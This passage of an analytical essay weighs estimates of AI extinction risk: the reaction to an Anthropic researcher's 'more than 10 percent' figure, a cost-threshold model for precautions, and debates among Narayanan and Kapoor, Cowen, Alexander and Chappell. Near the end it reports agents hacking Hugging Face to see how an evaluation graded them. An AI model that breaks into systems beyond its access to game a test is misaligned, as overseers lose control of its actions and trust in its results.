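Serazio may well be right about the effect, but it doesn't depend on anyone's intentions, so a listener can't use it to judge whether Hubinger's estimate was honest, let alone whether it was a good estimate.

There is better evidence against the claim that the warnings were a deliberate ploy. Coxon left two months before any of his equity would have vested, and told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". That evidence doesn't apply to Hubinger, who stayed. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) gives a broader reply, citing a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation. More than half gave at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. That covers more outcomes than Hubinger's estimate, so his figure is more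 alarming. Still, if so many researchers without a commercial motive give figures of 10 percent or more, Hubinger didn't need one to do the same. Alexander adds that many heads of AI companies gave the same warnings before they had companies.

Some people read the post as a confession. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport wrote that employees of an American company claimed to be building a weapon of mass destruction that they probably couldn't keep from going off by accident. He doesn't accept the estimate, because he doesn't believe that today's kind of AI agent can become superintelligent on its own. He still faults Anthropic, because the people who gave the estimate believe it and are continuing their work. He repeated a call to boycott Anthropic's and OpenAI's consumer products and suggested that Congress might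 act next.

When an employee of an AI company puts the probability of catastrophe at 10 percent, people argue about whether the number is right, as they would with a superforecaster, but they also ask why the employee still works there. That seems a reasonable question, and some would say that employees ought to face it. But it also gives anyone inside a company a strong reason to say "non-zero" next time, or to give no answer.

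Politicians responded within about two days. Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, described a "blind race to build a death machine first", and Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican who usually advocates faster AI development, called the risks "dangerous and frightening", according to Axios. A Pentagon official dismissed the warnings as a "doom loop". People who want AI regulation may therefore think the post was worth the trouble it caused.

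### Did outsiders misunderstand the 10 percent?

Outsiders aren't wrong to hear 10 percent as a safety alarm, even if researchers use it as shorthand for great uncertainty, as Axios suggests. If an engineer put the chance of a crash above one in ten, passengers would hardly be reassured to learn that the engineer was very unsure of the figure. Hubinger gave a minimum, presumably meaning that the risk was at least that high despite his uncertainty.

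Many outsiders probably missed the distinction between future AI and the models people were already using. In the Axios article's analogy, Boeing's head of safety warns passengers before takeoff about the next generation of aircraft, not the plane they are sitting in. Hubinger made the same distinction in a follow-up post, but fewer reports mentioned that post than the first one.

### Would a range or a refusal have gone better?

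If Hubinger had given a range, reporters might have quoted only one end of it. Axios wrote that Musk had put the risk "as high as 20%", and gave Amodei's estimate as 25 percent. Scribner, also writing for Axios that week, gave Amodei's as 10 to 25 percent. A range of 10 to 60 percent could easily have led to the headline "as high as 60 percent", which would have been accurate but much more frightening than what Hubinger said. With a range that started low, such as 1 to 50 percent, sceptics could have quoted the bottom and campaigners the top.

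If Hubinger had refused to give a number, headlines couldn't have quoted the 10 percent, but there would probably still have been an uproar. Most of the coverage, including Newport's attack, quotes Coxon and Marks alongside Hubinger, though neither gave a figure. Newport could have made nearly the same argument if Hubinger had written only that AI could kill everyone and that Anthropic had no plan. Hubinger could have avoided that argument only by not mentioning the danger at all.

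Answering in words also attracted criticism of its own. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, called Coxon's post vague and complained that it offered no proof and nothing for the public or regulators to act on. The journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting". These critics wanted specific incidents and proposals rather than probabilities, so a number wouldn't have satisfied them either. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, a piece for a campaign group, complained about the numbers themselves, saying that journalists repeat round figures and seldom ask for evidence. (The same piece gives Hubinger's floor as a flat "10% chance".)

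Hubinger might have done better to put what he said in his second post into the same sentence as the number. For example, he could have written, "Today's models pose very little risk of this, but I personally think there's a more than 10 percent chance that future AI kills everyone by 2036." Some outlets would still have shortened it, but those that dropped the > sign might have kept the words "more than."

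The number did help readers, because Axios could set it beside the estimates of Hinton, Musk and Amodei and show that Hubinger's opinion wasn't unusual among well-known figures in AI. Anyone who found the post could also see that "under 10%" was a mistake. If he had written "a serious chance" and a reporter had interpreted that as less than 10 percent, nobody could have proved the reporter wrong.

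## Does the case for precaution need a number?

A government deciding whether to take a precaution against AI needs to know whether p(doom) is high enough to justify the cost, but it doesn't need an exact figure. Suppose a loss *L* has probability *p*, and a precaution that costs *C* would cut that probability by a fraction *r*. The precaution prevents an average loss of *p* × *r* × *L*. It is worth taking when that is more than *C*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *C* ÷ (*r* × *L*).

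To compare ordinary costs with an existential catastrophe, count the catastrophe as a loss of 1,000 points. Here are two invented precautions:

- A testing rule for new AI models costs 1 point in delays and paperwork, and cuts the probability of catastrophe by a tenth. Its threshold is 1 ÷ (0.1 × 1,000), or 1 percent.
- A long pause in AI development costs 150 points, because new medicines and other benefits arrive years late, and cuts the probability by half. Its threshold is 150 ÷ (0.5 × 1,000), or 30 percent.

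The testing rule is an easy choice for someone who answers "10 to 90 percent". It gives up 1 point to prevent an average loss of 10 points if the probability is 10 percent, or 90 points if it is 90 percent. Narrowing the range would not change that person's support for the rule, much as Wiblin said that the exact figure would hardly change what he did. The choice would be hard for someone who answers "0.1 to 5 percent", because the rule is worthwhile only above 1 percent, which falls inside that range.

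### When the threshold falls inside the range

The 30 percent threshold for the pause lies between 10 and 90 percent, so the range doesn't settle whether to pause.

| Probability of catastrophe without a pause | Average loss without a pause | Average loss with a pause, including its cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 points | 200 points |
| 50% | 500 points | 400 points |
| 90% | 900 points | 600 points |

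One rule is to use the midpoint of the range. At 50 percent, the pause saves 100 points on average, so the person should support it. The rule is simple, but its result depends heavily on bounds that nobody has derived from anything. A colleague who answers "5 to 50 percent" has a midpoint of 27.5 percent and would have to oppose the same pause. Anyone with a best guess would do better to use that.

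A more cautious rule is to choose the option whose worst result is least bad. The worst result is 900 points without the pause and 600 with it, so this rule also favours pausing. It uses only the 90 percent end of the range, even if the person finds 10 percent much more plausible. It also depends on which dangers the person has thought of. Suppose a pause might let careless developers overtake careful ones, and so raise the probability from 90 to 95 percent instead of halving it. The worst result of pausing would be 150 + 950 = 1,100 points, and the rule would favour not pausing.

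A permissive rule allows any option that is best under some probability in the range. If going ahead is best at 10 percent and pausing is best at 90, someone whose range includes both may do either. The rule suits people with imprecise credences, and it still excludes some choices, such as a pause that costs more and achieves less than another. But a minister who follows it has to choose among the permitted options on other grounds, which could easily be short-term convenience.

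### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

All of this assumes that somebody has a probability, or at least a range, worth putting into the formula. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think nobody does. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they suggest that if they announced an 80 percent chance of aliens landing within ten years, readers would ask for the evidence. They argue that a government also owes people an explanation when it restricts what they may do, and that it shouldn't limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They don't object to academics or companies forecasting AI risk for their own purposes.

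They consider three ways in which a forecaster could justify a number to a sceptic.

Inductive estimates, such as those insurers make, rely on similar past events. A different choice of data might change a driver's estimated accident risk by 20 percent, but the estimate would still be good enough for selling insurance. For AI, people have tried basing estimates on animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps anyone judge how likely people are to build superintelligence or lose control of it.

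A deductive estimate relies on a trustworthy model of how the event comes about. Asteroids are the best example among existential risks, although that estimate is partly inductive. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them calculate how big an impact must be to darken the skies long enough to ruin agriculture. The nearest equivalents for AI are attempts to estimate how much computing power human-level AI needs, based on guesses about the brain. These guesses are much less reliable than the physics of asteroids, and the estimates don't address loss of control.

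That leaves subjective estimates, which rest on the forecaster's judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor call them "feelings dressed up as numbers" and cite the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament. After months of debate, a quarter of the AI experts still put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 12 percent or more, while another quarter put it at 0.25 percent or less. Three quarters of the superforecasters put it at 1 percent or less. Participants' written reasons were mostly speculation that anyone might offer. One was that AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet, because computers run faster in the cold.

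Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record can't make up for the missing explanation, because skill at predicting elections needn't carry over to something as different as AI catastrophe. They also describe two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one of them never reports anything below 1 percent. If the two forecast different sets of events, an evaluator using the Brier score would need about a trillion forecasts to tell reliably which of them is better.

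The statistical problem seems less serious than that, because an evaluator can look at unlikely events separately. If a forecaster gives 1 percent to each of 300 unrelated events whose true chance is one in a million, almost certainly none of them will happen. If 1 percent were right, there would be only about a 5 percent chance that none would happen. The doubt about whether forecasting skill carries over to AI is harder to answer.

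Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published numbers are too high. People who believe that AI can transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about AI may be more likely to take up forecasting. Some forecasting sites use a logarithmic score, which infinitely penalizes anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to guess high. The essay leaves out reasons why people might underestimate the risk. In a footnote, they justify this by saying that governments are being asked to restrict freedom because of high estimates, so the people who make those estimates have to defend them.

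Narayanan and Kapoor's last worry is that some people treat *L* as almost unlimited in the case of extinction, because extinction also prevents all the lives that might have followed. The threshold *C* ÷ (*r* × *L*) then falls towards zero, so nearly any precaution looks worthwhile at nearly any probability. They compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal reward makes it rational to believe in God. This is a good reason to distrust calculations with an unlimited loss, but a government can use a large finite loss instead.

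They recommend that governments choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. They think forecasters can still help by predicting nearer milestones, such as AI's effects on jobs. But they think governments should reject restrictions on AI development because they expect such restrictions to be unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk.

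### Can a policy avoid taking a view on the risk?

In a comment on the essay, Aryeh Englander agreed that the forecasts are unreliable, but argued that this also makes it hard to be confident that restrictions are unnecessary or would make things worse. He accepted policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but thought they should also help if the risk is high.

Hickman (2024), who discloses that she works at the forecasting site Metaculus, also replied. *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* argues that probabilities for rare and distant events are useful in general and can be useful for policy. According to a summary of the reply, forecasts show who consistently predicts AI progress accurately, and they complement methods such as scenario planning. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept much of this, since they also want forecasts of AI progress. They disagree with Hickman about whether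 someone who predicts AI progress well should also be trusted on the probability of extinction.

Another reader of the 2024 essay raised a problem with *p*, which has to be the probability of catastrophe *without* the precaution. If astronomers were sure that people would divert any dangerous asteroid, they might put the risk near zero, but people would still need to prepare a way of diverting one. It is much harder to imagine what would happen if people did nothing about AI than if they did nothing about asteroids, as Christiano found when he tried to say what "no effort" would mean.

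Narayanan and Kapoor restated their view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They added that a policy's effects are as uncertain as the risk, and that people may not know whether a policy helps or harms. They want governments to concentrate on resilience, meaning society's ability to limit harm and recover from it. Many of their proposals would help whatever AI turns out to be like, including early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, duties to report incidents and more research on risks. These measures cost little, so even a very low probability of catastrophe would presumably justify them.

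Some of their other proposals are harder to defend without a forecast. They cautiously recommend that governments promote competition and the open release of AI models, while acknowledging that this could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They think limits on who may build powerful AI might help contain a superintelligence but would concentrate power. Because neither policy is safe in every case, a government choosing between them has to judge, at least roughly, how likely an uncontrollable superintelligence is.

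Much of the disagreement is about what AI will be like. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly, that AI progress has strict speed limits, and that people can reduce the risk enough by controlling AI systems without aligning them. Resilience takes time to build, so it is a much better plan if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the pace of AI.

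They have since made their objection to restrictions more specific in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, which the Knight Institute published in May 2026. They accept that precaution is sometimes warranted, but want a stronger justification for a measure if it responds to harms nobody has demonstrated, burdens people who didn't cause the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. Voluntary testing before release is fairly mild by this standard, and they think it could give defenders time to prepare. They doubt that governments could keep dangerous abilities out of circulation for more than a few months, because other developers catch up so quickly. In the formula, that is a claim that *r* is small. But the essay is mostly about people who use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and the argument might work differently for an AI system that pursues its own goals.

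Their latest statement, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), doesn't return to probabilities either. In it, they announce a new research organisation and favour "a broad portfolio of defenses" that includes alignment, and they want resilience to become central.

### From "nobody knows" to "it will be fine"

People can also draw too much comfort from ignorance. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023), Scott Alexander describes an argument that starts with "we have no idea how this could go" and ends with "therefore, it'll be fine". He calls this the safe uncertainty fallacy and accuses the economist Tyler Cowen of committing it.

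Alexander was answering an essay that Cowen had just published, *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023). In it, Cowen recalls that nobody foresaw the long-term effects of the printing press or of fossil fuels. He recommends "radical agnosticism" about AI and considers every specific scenario pretty unlikely, including extinction. He also distrusts long chains of argument about doom. He thinks people who keep arguing about it tend to become more pessimistic, because it is easier to imagine how something could destroy a society than how the society would hold together.

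Alexander looked for a sound argument in this and tried three versions. The first is that new inventions rarely kill everyone, so the risk must be low. But the result depends on what one counts. Counting the major inventions that humanity survived, about a hundred, suggests a risk near 0 percent, while counting the times that a more intelligent human species replaced its predecessor, about a dozen, suggests a risk near 100 percent. The second version is that extinction is only one of a hundred possible outcomes and therefore has a 1 percent chance. By that logic, people could protect themselves from an approaching alien starship by thinking of more things the aliens might want. The third is that people should assume the risk is zero until somebody proves otherwise. Alexander says doctors reasoned this way early in the Covid pandemic, when nobody had yet studied whether the virus spread between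 humans.

These are good objections, but Alexander then makes a similar mistake himself. He says that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it 50 percent, although the answer depends on how one divides up the possible futures. (His own estimate at the time, 33 percent for extinction, didn't come from this rule.)

Cowen also makes an argument that the charge of fallacy doesn't apply to. He imagines a critic asking whether he would board a plane without knowing whether it could land safely. He answers that nobody can stay on the ground, because the long period of American dominance and slow technological change is ending anyway. He argues that AI could bring immense benefits and help with other existential risks, and that if America waited, it might face "a more Chinese version" of the alignment problem. He sees no prospect of an international agreement. He supports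 work on alignment and has funded some of it.

In the formula, Cowen's claim is that slowing down has a large cost *C*, while *r* is close to zero or even negative. If slowing down wouldn't reduce the risk, it isn't worth doing at any probability of catastrophe. The argument is coherent, and Cowen can make it without claiming that AI is safe. But it relies on forecasts about China, treaties and the benefits of AI, and a radical agnostic should be suspicious of those forecasts too.

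He could reply that short-term forecasts are easier, since he allows that people can make those imperfectly, but then the people he criticises can make some too. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI, and the…* gives the example of engineers, who can warn that a certain reactor design could melt down without predicting what nuclear power will do to civilisation.

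More recently, Cowen has challenged people who worry about AI to turn their fears into predictions that investors could use. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, replies that AI safety people have mostly given him optimistic investment advice, such as to buy shares in the chip maker Nvidia, and that it paid off well. That is some evidence that they understood how fast the industry would grow, but little evidence about extinction, because nobody could profit from predicting it.

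### Chappell's argument from a 1 percent chance

In *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, the philosopher Richard Chappell (2026) tries to justify concern about AI with as few assumptions as possible. He argues that people will eventually develop superintelligence, that reasonable uncertainty should leave at least a 1 percent chance of this happening within five years, and that nobody can be confident humanity would long survive it. Even if AI advances more gradually, he sees a credible risk that people will lose their power bit by bit. He thinks people shouldn't neglect credible near-term risks of this kind, so AI risk warrants urgent research and precautionary measures. He doesn't say which measures, because he is addressing people who think the subject isn't worth discussing.

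Chappell's earlier essay, *X-Risk Agnosticism*, laid the basis for this argument and covers all global catastrophes. He argues that a person who doesn't know how to estimate such risks should give some weight to several methods, including pessimistic ones. If someone thinks a method that yields 10 percent has a one in ten chance of being right, their overall estimate should be at least 1 percent. Chappell finds anything around 0.1 to 5 percent this century reasonable and leans towards 1 percent, though he admits that these are "basically made-up numbers". He compares the risk to that of a nuclear reactor, which needs safety engineers even if its chance of disaster is less than one in a thousand. He also rejects the opposite extreme of spending 99.9 percent of the world's resources on the problem.

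Chappell needs a rough estimate of the risk, though not a precise one. His 1 percent is the chance of superintelligence, and if superintelligence would lead to catastrophe with a probability of 10 to 90 percent, the chance of catastrophe is between 0.1 and 0.9 percent. This is below the testing rule's 1 percent threshold and far below the threshold for the pause, but well above the 0.01 percent threshold for a research programme. His 1 percent is only a minimum, however, and the risk over a century could be much higher.

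A commenter, the AI researcher fergusq, disputed both the probability and the conclusion. In fergusq's view, the chance of superintelligence in any given decade is far below 1 percent, and current language models lack abilities it would require, such as noticing what they can't do and learning it efficiently. Even at 1 percent, fergusq thought AI safety would be a poor cause to support, because plenty of people already work on it and nobody can usefully study a technology that doesn't exist.

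Chappell replied that superintelligence is more likely to arrive in a decade of extraordinary progress, when a fair number of experts take it seriously, than in an average decade. Fergusq answered with the example of Ada Lovelace, who warned in 1843 against exaggerated ideas of what Charles Babbage's planned computing machine could do. The field had moved fast, yet the first general-purpose digital computer was still a century away. Chappell pointed out that people in 1843 could have been 99 percent sure of hitting an obstacle and still given rapid progress a 1 percent chance. He seems right, because one case in which the unlikely thing didn't happen is hardly evidence against a probability of 1 percent.

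Fergusq's point about research would matter even at a high probability, since it amounts to saying that *r* is close to zero. The point has become weaker since January. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, describe how hundreds of OpenAI's agents got access to the internet and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find out how an evaluation was grading them. Researchers can study such real behaviour, although what they learn may not carry over to superintelligence.

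Another commenter rejected the premise that the risk is big enough, guessing that the chance of human extinction in the next ten years is one in ten million. At that probability, even the testing rule would cost 100,000 times more than it was worth. Chappell therefore needs a reason to think such a low estimate is too confident. He answers, as in his earlier essay, that people who can't tell which method is right shouldn't rely entirely on the most reassuring one.

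A person who gives some weight to every gloomy theory about AI should also give some weight to gloomy theories about precautions, for example that the powers needed to enforce a pause would lead to tyranny.

### Who has to prove what?

Ignorance alone supports neither precaution nor going ahead. Someone arguing for a precaution needs some reason to think that the probability of catastrophe could be above the threshold and that the precaution would reduce it. An opponent needs some reason to think that the precaution's drawbacks are too great, that it wouldn't work, or that the probability is below the threshold. If neither side has convincing evidence, the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof.

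Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden on people who want to restrict freedom, and Cowen does much the same. According to the description of EconTalk's *Tyler Cowen on the Risks and Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he says that people worried about AI need a more convincing case and are too willing to empower the state to reduce a risk that is far from certain.

Governments often put the burden of proof on those who create a risk. A drug company has to show that a medicine is safe before selling it, because patients would bear the harm. Someone could also use Narayanan and Kapoor's principle against AI companies. If reasonable people can reject the belief that superintelligence will be safe, a company that builds it exposes them to a danger they never accepted. Cowen's examples are the best reply, because a society that demanded proof of safety from every inventor might never have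 allowed the printing press.

The burden of proof hardly matters for measures that restrict very little, such as whistleblower protection and incident reporting. A government could adopt them whether it found Chappell or Narayanan and Kapoor more persuasive. A long pause is different, because either adopting or rejecting it could be a terrible mistake. A researcher who wants to help a government decide has to add something to "10 to 90 percent", such as whether they think the probability is above 30 percent.
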